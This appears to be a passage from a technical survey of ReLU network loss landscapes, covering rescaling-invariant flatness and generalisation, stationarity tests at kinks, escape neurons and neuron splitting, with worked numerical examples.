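The metric also requires rescalings to be the only weight changes that leave the training outputs unchanged to first order. Removing the rescalings leaves md dimensions, so this condition requires at least md data points. The network with 100 neurons and 10 inputs would need 1,000, so with 500 data points the construction does not apply anywhere in its weight space.

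None of the remedies makes the flatness measure invariant to joint flips. For example, a network that computes the tent function ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) fits the single training point x = 2 with target 0. All three neurons are on at this point, and the smallest Hessian trace among the network's rescalings is 35.8, with biases treated as weights on an extra input. Flipping the signs of all three neurons' input weights and biases leaves the function unchanged but turns the neurons off at x = 2, which reduces the trace to zero.

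### Whether flatter functions generalise better

To test their layer-wise measure, Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image network, 144 times on CIFAR-10 with four batch sizes and four kinds of random initialisation. At the last hidden layer, the trace version of the measure had a correlation of 0.91 with generalisation error. After they rescaled whole layers by random factors between 5 and 25, the raw Hessian measures correlated only weakly with generalisation error, while the weighted measures did not change.

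The weight norm may explain much of this correlation. Petzka and colleagues point out that in linear regression with the squared loss, the Hessian does not depend on the weights, so the largest-eigenvalue version of the measure is a constant times ‖w‖². Any difference in score between two minima then comes from their weight norms, not their curvature.

Yi and colleagues connect their path-based flatness to generalisation through a PAC-Bayes bound, which puts an upper limit on the expected loss after random changes to the network. Smaller changes bring this loss closer to the network's own but loosen the bound. Their experimental evidence is a picture of the loss around two trained models, where the model that generalised better lay in the flatter valley.

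Miyagawa proves a more direct link for networks that fit their data exactly under the squared loss. The input weights multiply the inputs, so if small changes to the weights hardly affect the outputs, small changes to the inputs hardly affect them either. A network that is correct at a training point then stays nearly correct close by. If F is the quotient trace, with the loss averaged over the data, the expected squared error on new inputs is at most

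2νε²(KF + ℓ²) + 4M²δ.

Here ε is the radius of a neighbourhood around each training input, δ is the share of new inputs that fall outside all the neighbourhoods, and ν is at least 1 and is larger when new inputs are concentrated in a few of them. The target function changes at a rate of at most ℓ, and M bounds the size of both the target and the network's output. K depends on the weights, the metric and the lengths of the inputs. The proof also assumes noise-free labels and a network that is linear within each neighbourhood.

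The bound is useful only if most new inputs lie close to training inputs, which is a strong requirement in high dimensions. Miyagawa's experiment was designed to meet this requirement, with 25 training inputs on the unit sphere in four dimensions and test inputs drawn from balls of radius 0.15 around them. Of the 32 runs, 28 fitted the data, and in all 28 the error was below the bound. This agrees with the theorem but does not show that the flatter of two networks usually has the smaller error, especially since K also varies between networks.

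Miyagawa also shows how SGD could favour small F, using steps that follow the gradient in the quotient metric, with batch size B and step size η. Suppose that near an exact fit, one such step does not increase the expected squared distance from the minimum, whatever the direction of the displacement. Summing this condition over a set of perpendicular directions gives 2F ≥ ηF²/B, and hence F ≤ 2B/η. Ordinary SGD follows the raw gradient, which changes under rescaling, so the theorem does not show that ordinary training finds minima with small F.

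Vardhan and colleagues ask whether rescaling can make a network that generalizes poorly as flat as the flattest network that fits the training data. They study targets that depend on a few directions of a high-dimensional Gaussian input, with as many data points n as input dimensions and at least as many neurons. For ReLU, they find a class of exact fits with large error on new data whose trace is about √n times the lower bound for all exact fits, even after the rescaling that reduces it most. With 10,000 data points, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The networks in this class have input weights nearly perpendicular to the directions the target depends on, and other networks that generalize poorly might still be among the flattest.

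Vardhan and colleagues prove that the flattest exact fits generalise under three strong assumptions: the target is close to a sum of functions of single directions, a small network can approximate it very accurately, and the labels have very little noise. For a target of typical size 1, with 1,000 data points and 2,000 neurons, the standard deviation of the noise must be below roughly 0.0007, up to constant factors.

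The proof applies to networks whose output weights a_i are all of order 1/m once the input weights are rescaled to length one. For ReLU, this condition seems stricter than being flattest, because the smallest trace in a family is proportional to Σ|a_i|, which is the same for one neuron with output weight 1 as for 1,000 neurons with output weight 0.001 each.

The experiments used 100 inputs, 500 data points and 5,000 neurons. Input weights were drawn at random with a chosen alignment to the relevant directions, and the output weights that gave the smallest trace were then solved for, without training the networks. When the target was a sum of five one-direction functions, flatter networks had lower error for every activation tested. When the target was a single ReLU, flatness was only weakly related to error for ReLU networks, because some badly aligned networks were flat too. Flatness also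 did not predict error for a target that depended on 50 directions at once, which a two-layer network cannot approximate well.

Vardhan and colleagues also cite a counterexample by Wen and colleagues, in which some of the flattest two-layer networks fail to learn a simple logical rule from inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. So even after accounting for rescaling, flatness is linked to generalisation for some kinds of data but not in general. Outside special models, no known training method reliably reaches the flattest fits.

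### Flatness in uncertainty estimates

The Laplace approximation also uses curvature, to estimate how uncertain a trained network's predictions are. It places a Gaussian over the weights, centred on their trained values and narrower in directions of high curvature. The method requires a prior, usually a Gaussian centred at zero with the same precision λ (inverse variance) for every weight. Practitioners often choose λ to maximise the evidence, an estimate of the probability the model assigns to the training data, averaged over weights drawn from the prior.

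Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that both λ and the evidence depend on scale. For one ReLU neuron with positive weights and positive inputs, the chosen precision is

λ = (√(κ²q² + 4κ) − κq)/2,

where q = w² + a² and κ is the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance. With one data point at x = 1 and noise variance 1, λ is 0.41 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (0.1, 10).

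In a larger test, Pal and Rai trained a ReLU network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and made 20 randomly rescaled copies. The chosen λ varied by a factor of four between copies, and some predicted probabilities differed by up to 0.26. Rescaling can also change which model the evidence favours. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with hidden layers of 64 and 128 neurons, the evidence favoured the narrower one when both were mildly rescaled. When Pal and Rai rescaled the narrower network strongly, the evidence favoured the wider one in all 400 comparisons, though neither network's predictions had changed.

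To fix this, Pal and Rai move each network to a fixed member of its rescaling family before applying the method. They choose the member for which s^(1−γ) = t^γ, where s is the norm of a neuron's input weights and t is the norm of its output weights. Setting γ = 0 gives input weights of norm one, γ = ½ gives balanced neurons, and γ = 1 gives output weights of norm one. For any fixed γ, all rescaled copies of a network then give the same results. But different values of γ amount to different priors, so Pal and Rai use the evidence to select γ, obtaining ¼ for the Fashion-MNIST network and ½ for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

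The method was also tested on ResNet-50, a much larger image network, but only on its last layer. The average negative log-probability of the correct class, where lower is better, was 0.76 for the network as trained and 1.04 on average after random rescaling. Moving to the balanced member gave 0.76 again, because training had already brought the network close to it.

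## Telling a local minimum from a saddle

Comparing the flatness of two supposed minima makes sense only if both are minima. In a ReLU network, a negative eigenvalue of the Hessian can show that a point is a saddle. But the usual test can't confirm a minimum, because it requires every eigenvalue to be positive and the rescaling invariance makes some of them zero.

### Where the Hessian gives no answer

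The problem can arise with only two data points, (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target −1. A single ReLU neuron with input weights w = (w₁, w₂) = (1, −1) and output weight a = 1 outputs 1 on the first point and 0 on the second, so the loss is ½. Close to this setting the loss is ½(aw₁ − 1)² + ½, so this setting is a minimum. But the Hessian has eigenvalues 2, 0 and 0. One flat direction comes from rescaling and the other from w₂, which has no effect while the neuron is off at the second data point.

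Larger networks usually have no such simple formula for telling a minimum from a saddle. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Efficiently Testing Local Optimality and Escaping Saddles for ReLU Networks*, propose a test that leaves out the rescaling directions and examines the curvature in the others. If the curvature is also zero in one of those, as it is here, the test does not determine whether the point is a minimum or a saddle.

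The loss may have no Hessian at a kink. If w_i·x_k = 0 for M pairs of a neuron and a data point, these pairs divide the surrounding weight space into as many as 2^M regions, each with its own gradient and Hessian. Yun and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on random data and counted the pairs whose dot product, including the bias, ended within 0.00001 of zero. With one hidden neuron, 100 inputs and 1,000 data points, the average over 40 runs was 36 pairs, which gives up to about 69 billion regions. With ten neurons, 1,000 inputs and 10,000 data points, the average was 1,058 pairs. The final loss stayed well above zero in all these settings, so the counts may not apply to networks that fit their data.

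Within a region the slope is a linear function of the direction, so it is enough to check the slopes along the region's edges. Neighbouring regions share most of their edges, so there is no need to check every region separately. If each neuron's kink points are linearly independent, M pairs produce only 2M edges.

### Stationary points at a kink

Wu and colleagues use the condition for stationary points introduced earlier, which does not need a gradient. The one-sided slope of L at a weight setting θ, in a direction p, is the limit of

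(L(θ + tp) − L(θ))/t

as t shrinks to zero from above. A point is directionally stationary if none of its one-sided slopes is negative.

Many papers on ReLU networks use a weaker condition, Clarke stationarity. A point is Clarke stationary if zero is a weighted average of the values that the gradient approaches along sequences of smooth points leading to that point. *Understanding Notions of Stationarity in Non-Smooth Optimization* (Li, So and Ma, 2020) illustrates this with |x|, which has slopes −1 and 1 on either side of 0. The weighted averages of these slopes fill the interval from −1 to 1, which contains zero, so x = 0 is Clarke stationary.

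Near 0, the function −|x| has the same two slopes as |x|, 1 and −1, so 0 is Clarke stationary for −|x| as well, even though it is a maximum. The directional derivatives at 0 are 1 in both directions for |x| and −1 in both directions for −|x|, so 0 is directionally stationary only for |x|.

This difference affects how quickly gradient descent moves away from the point. On −|x| with step size 0.01, every step moves x by 0.01 away from 0, so reaching a distance of 0.1 takes ten steps whether x starts at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹². On the smooth function −x²/2, which has zero slope at 0, each step multiplies x by 1.01, so reaching the same distance takes about 1,160 steps from 10⁻⁶ and about 2,550 from 10⁻¹². Gradient descent takes longer to leave a directionally stationary point the closer it comes to it, which does not happen at the peak of −|x|. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for functions of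 one variable made of two polynomial pieces with random coefficients.

Every directionally stationary point is also Clarke stationary. Papers still use the weaker Clarke condition partly because general convergence theorems for stochastic gradient methods guarantee it.

Checking the slopes along the coordinate axes, as in a 2022 definition by Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, would not be enough. Wu and colleagues give the example |x − y| − |x + y| + z². At the origin, its one-sided slope is zero along every axis, but moving to (t, t, 0) with t > 0 lowers the function by 2t.

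### Length, direction and output weight

For a two-layer network, better axes separate the length of each neuron's input weight vector from its direction. For a neuron with input weights w and output weight a, any small change in w combines a change in length with a turn towards some unit vector τ perpendicular to w. Only the turn can move a data point x_k across the neuron's kink, because changing the length of w preserves the sign of w·x_k.

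Write r_k = f(x_k) − y_k for the error on data point k, as before. For a ReLU neuron, let

q = Σ r_k x_k,

with the sum running over the data points that activate the neuron. Let q(τ) be the same sum after a tiny turn towards τ, which adds the data points on the kink that the turn switches on. For other two-slope activations, both sums run over all the data points not on the kink, each weighted by the slope that applies to it. The one-sided slopes of the loss are then

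- for the output weight: w·q
- for the length of w: a (w·q)/‖w‖
- for a turn towards τ: a τ·q(τ)

The first comes from raising a by a small amount t, which raises the output at an active data point by t(w·x_k) and so changes the loss by t r_k(w·x_k). These changes add up to t(w·q) over the active points. The other two follow in the same way.

Positive homogeneity makes the length slope times ‖w‖ equal to a times the output-weight slope. This is the identity w·∇_w L = a ∂_a L from the discussion of flat directions. If w and a are both nonzero, one slope is zero exactly when the other is, so only one needs checking. If a = 0, the length slope is automatically zero, but w·q = 0 must still be checked. If w = 0, there is no length direction, and every direction counts as a turn.

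Wu and colleagues show that a point is directionally stationary exactly when, for every neuron, the output-weight slope and the length slope are zero and no turning slope is negative. Turning slopes can be positive because, at a kink, the loss can rise in two opposite directions. Away from kinks, turning towards τ and towards −τ give opposite slopes, so both must be zero and the conditions reduce to a zero gradient.

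For the two data points above, the neuron with w = (1, 0) and a = 1 is at a stationary point on a kink in the loss. It fits the first data point. At the second, w·x = 0, so the output is 0 while the target is −1, and the error is 1. Turning w towards (0, 1) switches the neuron on at the second data point and moves the output further from the target, so the loss has slope 1 in that direction. Turning w towards (0, −1) leaves the neuron off there, so the slope is 0. The loss is not differentiable at this point, but the point is stationary because no direction has a negative slope.

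More generally, a data point on a neuron's kink must satisfy a r_k ≥ 0 if that neuron's kink points are linearly independent. Linear independence lets us choose a τ that moves only point k off the kink. When we add the slopes towards τ and −τ, all the other terms cancel, leaving a r_k |τ·x_k|. If this sum were negative, at least one of the slopes would be negative, and the loss would decrease in that direction. Tian and So (2023), in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*, use a slightly weaker condition on the data to reduce the whole stationarity check to one small convex optimisation problem per neuron, solvable in polynomial time. Linear independence holds with probability one for data from a continuous distribution, but it can fail when some input features take only a few values.

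Without structure of this kind, even the first-order check is hard. Tian and So prove that it is co-NP-hard for general piecewise linear functions and for a small convolutional network with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values. Limiting the number of weights only partly helps. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, 2026) shows that the running time of any exact deterministic method must grow like the size of the problem raised to a power proportional to the number of weights. The result assumes that finding large groups of mutually connected points in a graph is about as hard as computer scientists believe.

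### Escape neurons

Ye points out that every directionally stationary point of a piecewise linear function is a local minimum. The squared loss has curvature, so a stationary point can be a saddle, and telling it from a local minimum requires a further condition.

Wu and colleagues find this condition in the formula for turning. With one output, a hidden neuron at a stationary point is an escape neuron if, for some τ, the slope a τ·q(τ) is zero but τ·q(τ) is not, which requires a = 0. Their theorem states that a stationary point with no escape neurons is a local minimum. With one output, a stationary point with an escape neuron is also guaranteed not to be a local minimum.

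Therefore, with one output, any stationary point where all output weights are nonzero is a local minimum. We can use this to identify both minima described above, the smooth one at w = (1, −1) and the one on a kink at w = (1, 0), without computing a Hessian.

The paper's proof expands the loss to fourth order within each region around the stationary point. For one output there is a shorter argument. Change each output weight from a_i to a_i + t_i and turn each neuron's input weights by a distance s_i towards some τ_i, with any change of length as well. If D_k is the resulting change in the output at data point k, the loss changes by Σ r_k D_k + ½ Σ D_k². For small changes, the condition w_i·q_i = 0 removes everything from the first sum except the terms that involve turning. What remains is

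Σ (a_i + t_i) s_i τ_i·q_i(τ_i) + ½ Σ D_k²,

where the first sum now runs over neurons. The squares cannot be negative. If a_i is nonzero, a small t_i cannot reverse its sign, and since a_i τ_i·q_i(τ_i) is at least zero at a stationary point, the neuron's term is at least zero too. If a_i = 0 and the neuron is not an escape neuron, its term is zero. So if there are no escape neurons, no small change lowers the loss.

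For a neuron with a = 0, nonzero input weights and no data point on its kink, the check is short. The condition w·q = 0 makes q perpendicular to w, so the neuron is an escape neuron exactly when q is not zero. A neuron that is strictly off for all the data has q = 0 and is never an escape neuron. If w and a are both zero, the neuron is an escape neuron when

Σ r_k ReLU(τ·x_k)

is nonzero for some τ, which means that a neuron pointing in that direction could reduce the errors. Wu and colleagues also use these checks to work out when copying a neuron preserves a minimum.

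### The sign of a zero output weight

An escape neuron makes it possible to lower the loss because its output weight a is zero and can be given whichever sign is needed. Suppose τ·q(τ) = −2 for some τ. Turning w towards τ has no effect while a = 0, since the neuron contributes nothing to the output. But if we first raise a slightly above zero, the loss has a negative slope as w turns towards τ. If τ·q(τ) were 2, lowering a slightly below zero would do the same.

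In the earlier example, the data points are (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target −1. At w = (1, 1) and a = 0, the network outputs zero, the errors are −1 and 1, and the loss is 1. Both data points activate the neuron, so q = −(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (−1, 1). The slope in a is zero because q is perpendicular to w, and the length and turning slopes are zero because a = 0. The point is therefore stationary, and the neuron is an escape neuron because q is not zero.

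Now set a = t and move w by s along (1, −1)/√2. The outputs become t(1 + s/√2) and t(1 − s/√2), and the loss is

1 − √2 ts + t²(1 + s²/2).

With s = 0.1 and t = 0.05, the loss is about 0.9954. Lowering the loss requires both changes, because it stays at 1 when t = 0 and rises to 1 + t² when s = 0. The turn must also be large enough relative to t for the middle term to outweigh t². For small steps, this means s must exceed about 0.7t. If t is negative, w has to turn the other way.

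A neuron with a positive output weight can turn until it fits the first data point but not the second, and one with a negative output weight can fit the second but not the first. The loss is ½ in both cases. A single ReLU neuron cannot do better here, because its outputs at the two points can't have opposite signs.

Changing a alone raises the loss, so the starting point is a saddle rather than a local maximum. Wu and colleagues use the same argument to prove that a local maximum can occur only where every neuron outputs zero on every data point.

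Rescaling maps saddles to saddles, so every point with w = (c, c), c > 0 and a = 0 is also a saddle. As in the earlier example, the Hessian's negative eigenvalue shrinks towards zero as c grows. But the errors and the set of active data points do not change, so q stays the same and the escape neuron is just as easy to detect.

Wu and colleagues show that in networks with one output, every stationary point that is not a local minimum has a direction in which the loss falls in proportion to the square of the distance. If the loss is smooth at such a point, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there. The Hessian test is normally inconclusive when some eigenvalues are zero and none is negative, but in these networks a smooth stationary point of this kind is a local minimum. This is special to the squared loss and the two-layer structure. It fails for x³, for example, whose second derivative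 is zero at 0 even though 0 is not a local minimum.

Gradient descent does not always find a direction of descent from a saddle, at least when the function has kinks. Wu and colleagues give the example |x| + y|y|, which has a saddle at the origin and falls like −y² for negative y. Gradient descent that starts at y = 1 with a step size below ¼ approaches y = 0 from above and never crosses it.

### Applying the test to trained weights

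Trained weights are never exactly stationary, and they almost never lie on a kink. If a minimum lies on a kink, the gradient can be large even very close to it. For example, the slope of |x| has size 1 everywhere except at 0, so one could never find its minimum by waiting for the gradient to become small.

Tian and So avoid this problem by rounding the weights before testing them. For a chosen distance δ, their method searches for nearby input weights that lie exactly on the kinks the neuron almost touches and stay clear of the others. If the rounded weights are within δ of the originals, they run the exact stationarity test on the rounded weights. Any point that passes therefore has a nearly stationary point close by. Under their condition on the data, the method also detects every point that is close enough to a stationary one. Since the right δ isn't known in advance, they start with a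 large value and keep halving it.

This procedure tests for stationarity but not for escape neurons. To find those, an analyst must also decide which small output weights count as zero. Wu and colleagues make this decision by following the weights during training.

Their main experiment, mentioned earlier, used 50 ReLU neurons and five data points. The inputs were −1, −0.6, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, each with a second coordinate equal to 1, and the targets were 0.28, −0.1, 0.03, 0.23 and −0.22. All the weights started as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.000005. Gradient descent ran for 500,000 epochs with a step size of 0.001. The loss stayed almost constant for long periods but dropped sharply near epochs 42,000 and 152,000, then settled on a final plateau.

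Until the first drop in the loss, the network's output was close to zero everywhere, so the errors were the targets with their signs reversed. The group of neurons that settled on a kink had gathered at about 2.53 radians, at right angles to the fifth input. The sum Σ r_k ReLU(τ·x_k) is about −0.38 in that direction, so a neuron with zero weights is an escape neuron at the nearby stationary point, and a small positive output weight in that direction lowers the loss. During the first drop, this group grew and gave the learned function its first kink. A second group was still tiny at epoch 152,000, and its later growth produced the second drop and another kink.

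After that, the only neurons with tiny weights were off for all five data points, so they could not be escape neurons. Wu and colleagues conclude that the last plateau was near a local minimum. When training starts from tiny weights, a neuron's input and output weights stay about the same size, so the neurons to check are those where both are small. The Hessian test could not have been used here because the first group stayed on a kink.

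As a check, they added small random noise to all the final weights 5,000 times, and the loss rose every time. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the network has 150 weights, so a random step usually has only a small component along any one direction, and the test could easily miss a narrow set of directions in which the loss falls.

A local minimum can still be a poor fit. The same network reached zero loss when its initial weights were 175 times larger, so the final plateau in the first run was not a global minimum. *Piecewise Linear Activations Substantially Shape the Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) proves that networks with piecewise linear activations have infinitely many local minima that are not global. The assumptions are mild: the data points are distinct, no linear model fits them, the hidden layers are wider than the output layer, and the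 activation has a kink where the slopes on the two sides do not add up to zero. For networks with one hidden layer, the paper also shows that within each region between kinks in the loss surface, all local minima have the same loss and form a connected valley.

### Several outputs

In a network with several outputs, each neuron has, for every output j, an output weight a_j and a vector q_j calculated from that output's errors. The slope for a turn towards τ is the sum of a_j τ·q_j(τ) over the outputs. A neuron is an escape neuron if, for some τ, this sum is zero but at least one τ·q_j(τ) is not. With several outputs, the terms of the sum can cancel, so an escape neuron may have nonzero output weights.

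Wu and colleagues saw this happen in a network with two inputs, two outputs and 50 neurons, trained on four data points. The run escaped from three saddles. Near the third, one neuron had output weights of about 0.37 and −0.53, and for one direction τ the values of τ·q_j(τ) were about 0.18 and 0.12. Multiplying each weight by its corresponding value gives two products that almost cancel. The loss then fell because a group of neurons that already had sizeable weights split apart, not because tiny ones grew. At the end of the run, the only data point with an error left activated no neuron, so every q_j was zero and there were no escape neurons. The theorem guarantees that such a stationary point is a local minimum for any number of outputs.

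The converse fails with two outputs, as a small change to the saddle example demonstrates. Keep the targets 1 and −1 for one output and add another output whose target is 2 at both data points. Let the neuron have w = (1, 1), with output weight 2 for the new output and 0 for the old one. The new output fits its targets exactly, and the old one has the same errors as before. The point is stationary, and the neuron is an escape neuron because q is still (−1, 1) for the old output. But if we set the old output weight to t and turn w by s, as before, the loss becomes

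1 − √2 ts + t²(1 + s²/2) + 2s².

The last term is the loss that turning adds by changing the new output. It is large enough that the loss rises for every small s and t other than zero. With s = 0.1 and t = 0.05, the loss is now 1.0154 instead of 0.9954.

Changing the other weights at the same time does not lower the loss. As long as both data points activate the neuron, the matrix of outputs, with one row per output and one column per data point, has proportional rows. The Eckart–Young theorem on matrix approximation implies that no such matrix is closer to the targets than the network's current outputs. The point is therefore a local minimum with an escape neuron. A network with one output cannot have such a minimum, because an escape neuron's only output weight is zero, so rotating its input weights leaves the loss unchanged.

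Wu and colleagues leave open whether such minima exist and expect them to be rare. This example doesn't depend on an exact choice of targets, since small changes to them only move the minimum slightly. But it has fewer hidden neurons than outputs, which is unusual in practice. For a network with several outputs, an escape neuron is therefore a reason to look for a direction that lowers the loss, but an analyst still has to check whether the loss falls.

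## Splitting a hidden neuron in two

Every stationary point of a narrow network gives stationary points of any wider one. At a stationary point of the narrow network, one hidden neuron (w, a) can be replaced by two neurons with the same input weights w and output weights λa and (1 − λ)a. Their contributions add up to a σ(w·x) for any number λ, including negative ones, so the network still computes the same function.

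If σ is smooth and the original network is at a stationary point, the wider network is too. The derivative of the loss with respect to either copy's output weight is Σ r_k σ(w·x_k), where r_k is again the error on data point k. This is the same as for the original neuron, so it is still zero. The derivatives with respect to the copies' input weights are λ and 1 − λ times the original ones, so they are also zero. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved this for networks with one output. Each stationary point of the narrow network becomes a line of stationary points in the wider one, parameterized by λ. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* calls the general result the embedding principle.

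The line adds a flat direction that does not come from rescaling. Moving along it raises one output weight and lowers the other by the same amount, so the path is straight and the loss stays exactly constant.

### What happens when the copies separate

Whether a point on the line is a minimum depends on what happens when the copies stop being identical. Move their input weights to w + (1 − λ)δ and w − λδ. They now differ by a small vector δ, while their average, weighted by λ and 1 − λ, is still w. On an input x the copies together output

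λa σ(w·x + (1 − λ)δ·x) + (1 − λ)a σ(w·x − λδ·x).

The first-order changes cancel, because λ(1 − λ) − (1 − λ)λ = 0. The second-order changes add up to

½ a σ″(w·x)(δ·x)² [λ(1 − λ)² + (1 − λ)λ²] = ½ λ(1 − λ) a σ″(w·x)(δ·x)².

Multiplying by the errors and summing over the data shows that, to second order, the loss changes by

½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀBδ, with B = Σ r_k a σ″(w·x_k) x_k x_kᵀ.

The matrix B does not depend on λ. The factor λ(1 − λ) is positive when the two output weights have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, so the same B can give a minimum on one part of the line and a saddle on another.

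| Eigenvalues of B | λ between 0 and 1 | λ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | local minima | saddles |
| All negative | saddles | local minima |
| Some of each sign | saddles | saddles |

Fukumizu and Amari prove this for one output, starting from a local minimum of the narrow network's loss where the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. Changing other weights at the same time does not affect the result, because separating the copies has no first-order effect on the output while they coincide, whatever the other weights are, so the mixed second derivatives are zero. In suitable coordinates, the wide network's Hessian consists of the narrow network's Hessian, the block λ(1 − λ)B, and a zero for λ.

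At λ = 0 and λ = 1, one copy has output weight zero and the block is zero. If B has a nonzero eigenvalue, these points are still saddles, because the line contains saddles with the same loss arbitrarily close to them. When all of B's eigenvalues have the same sign, the Hessian at these points has no negative eigenvalue, and the loss falls only in proportion to the cube of the distance from them. One-output ReLU networks have no saddles of this kind, because the loss near their saddles always falls in proportion to the square of the distance.

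The errors determine the sign of B. Suppose a single tanh neuron has w = 1 and a = 1, and the data points x = 0.5, 1 and 2 have targets 0.557, 0.662 and 0.998. Up to rounding, this is a local minimum with errors −0.095, 0.100 and −0.034, and B is a single number, about −0.028. If we split the neuron into two with output weight 0.5 each and move their input weights to 1.2 and 0.8, the loss falls from 0.01004 to 0.00965.

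Reflecting the targets about the network's outputs makes them 0.367, 0.862 and 0.930. The neuron is still at a local minimum, but the errors and B have changed sign, and the same separation now raises the loss from 0.01014 to 0.01085. Separating equal halves lowers the output at all three points because tanh curves downwards for positive inputs. The drop is largest at x = 1, which helped with the original targets because the output there was too high. If the narrow network fits its data exactly, B is zero and every split is a global minimum.

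### Evidence for the minima and the plateaus

When Fukumizu and Amari wrote, nobody had a general proof that networks of this kind have local minima that are not global. Their theorem provides one, because B is a single number when the input is one-dimensional and there is no bias, and unless that number is zero, part of the line consists of local minima.

They checked such a case numerically, with a sigmoid activation and 100 data points. The best single neuron had input weight 0.475 and output weight 0.984, and B was 1.910. They split it into equal halves and tried a million random perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each weight, and the loss rose every time. With only four weights, random steps explore the directions around a point far better than in the 150-weight network of the previous section.

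In a test with two inputs and three tanh neurons, B often had eigenvalues of both signs, but for some datasets and starting weights they all had the same sign. Fukumizu and Amari started training near one of the resulting minima and updated the weights after each data point. The error hardly changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped suddenly. Their explanation is that the weights are drawn to the segment of minima, drift along it at random because each data point moves them differently, and escape once they reach the part of the line made up of saddles. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) analysed the same model and found that this noise can make learning much slower than it is with noiseless gradient descent.

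Training ends on such a segment more often when the neurons have no biases. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when small networks without biases learned a function of two inputs, between 10% and 30% of the runs ended with duplicated neurons. With biases, almost none did. A bias adds a row and a column to B, so one more eigenvalue has to have the same sign as the rest.

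### Several outputs and several copies

With several outputs, a split usually gives a saddle. For each output j, let

q_j = Σ r_kj σ′(w·x_k) x_k,

where r_kj is the error in output j on data point k. At a stationary point the slope in w is zero, so the sum of a_j q_j over the outputs is zero. With one output and a ≠ 0, this means q = 0. With several outputs, the terms can cancel without being zero individually.

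If q_j is nonzero for some output j, we can separate the two copies' input weights by δ while raising output weight j by t in one copy and lowering it by t in the other. The change in output weights alone leaves the loss the same, but the two changes together add t δ·q_j to it. We can choose the sign of this term, and it outweighs the term with B when δ is small relative to t. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) use this in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* to prove that splitting gives saddles under mild conditions. When B is nonzero, a minimum can remain a minimum after the split only if every q_j is zero and B does not have eigenvalues of both signs. Martinelli and colleagues cite an argument by Petzka and Sminchisescu that the conditions for a stable split are very unlikely to all hold at once in practice.

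A neuron can also split into k copies whose coefficients λ₁, …, λ_k add up to 1, which gives a flat family of dimension k − 1. The Hessian that Fukumizu and colleagues derive extends the sign rule to this case. Suppose the network has one output and all the coefficients are nonzero. If B is positive definite (all eigenvalues positive), the minimum remains a minimum when all the coefficients are positive. If B is negative definite, it remains a minimum when exactly one coefficient is positive, as with 2, −½ and −½. Any other combination gives a saddle.

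### Splitting a ReLU neuron

The second derivative of ReLU is zero away from the kink, so B is zero when no data point lies on the neuron's kink. The copies can then move slightly apart without changing the output on any data point, as long as their weighted average stays fixed.

Positive homogeneity also permits a more general split, into copies (β_l w, γ_l a) with every β_l above 0 and

Σ β_l γ_l = 1.

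Each copy contributes γ_l a ReLU(β_l w·x) = β_l γ_l a ReLU(w·x), so the total is unchanged when the products β_l γ_l sum to 1. With two copies, the four factors satisfy the single equation β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂ = 1, which leaves three degrees of freedom. Two of these rescale the copies, and the third corresponds to λ = β₁γ₁.

Wu and colleagues find exactly when such a split preserves a stationary point. It multiplies the slope in the output weight by β_l, and the slopes for changing the length and direction of w by γ_l. Slopes that were zero stay zero. But at a kink, the slope for turning w can be positive, and a negative γ_l makes it negative. This gives two rules:

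- The split preserves stationarity if and only if all the turning slopes of the original neuron are zero or every γ_l is at least 0.
- The split turns a minimum without escape neurons into another such minimum if and only if all the turning slopes are zero or every γ_l is above 0.

The rules differ at γ_l = 0 because a copy with zero output weight becomes an escape neuron if the original had a positive turning slope. In a network with one output, no local minimum has escape neurons, so the rule for minima applies to every local minimum.

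The example with data points (1, 0), target 1, and (0, 1), target −1, illustrates both cases. At w = (1, −1) and a = 1, no data point is on the kink. The neuron is at a minimum with loss ½, and splitting it into copies with output weights 2 and −1 preserves that minimum, as would any other split. At w = (1, 0), the loss is still ½, but the second data point is now on the kink, and turning w towards (0, 1) has slope 1. After the same split, turning the copy with output weight −1 has slope −1, so the point is no longer stationary. If that copy's input weights move to (1, 1), the network becomes

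2 ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

which outputs 1 and −1 on the two data points and has zero loss. Splitting the neuron into two positive halves would have left it at a minimum.

Wu and colleagues point out that this can be used to grow a network stuck at a poor minimum. For a network with one output, the method is to split a neuron with a positive turning slope and give at least one copy a γ_l of zero or less.

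ReLU has no counterpart to the row in the table for smooth activations where opposite signs preserve the minimum and equal signs destroy it. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, which acts like a very large positive σ″ concentrated at one point. A data point on the kink so acts like a very large contribution to B with the sign of a r_k. If the neuron's kink points are linearly independent, stationarity requires a r_k ≥ 0, so this contribution cannot be negative.

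A theorem by Fukumizu and colleagues implies that certain splits of a ReLU neuron turn a minimum into a saddle, which seems to contradict these rules. The theorem assumes that no data point is on the neuron's kink and that some q_j is nonzero. Wu and colleagues show that, with the squared loss, every q_j is zero for a neuron with no data point on its kink at a minimum without escape neurons, so the theorem does not apply there.

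It does apply to the two-output minimum from the previous section, which has an escape neuron with w = (1, 1), output weights 2 and 0, and a loss of 1. Splitting this neuron into equal halves and changing their input weights to (1 + s, 1 − s) and (1 − s, 1 + s) keeps the first output at its target of 2 on both data points. If the halves also get weights t and −t for the second output, that output becomes 2ts on one data point and −2ts on the other, where its targets are 1 and −1. The loss is then (1 − 2ts)², which is below 1 for any small positive s and t, so adding a second neuron has turned the minimum into a saddle.

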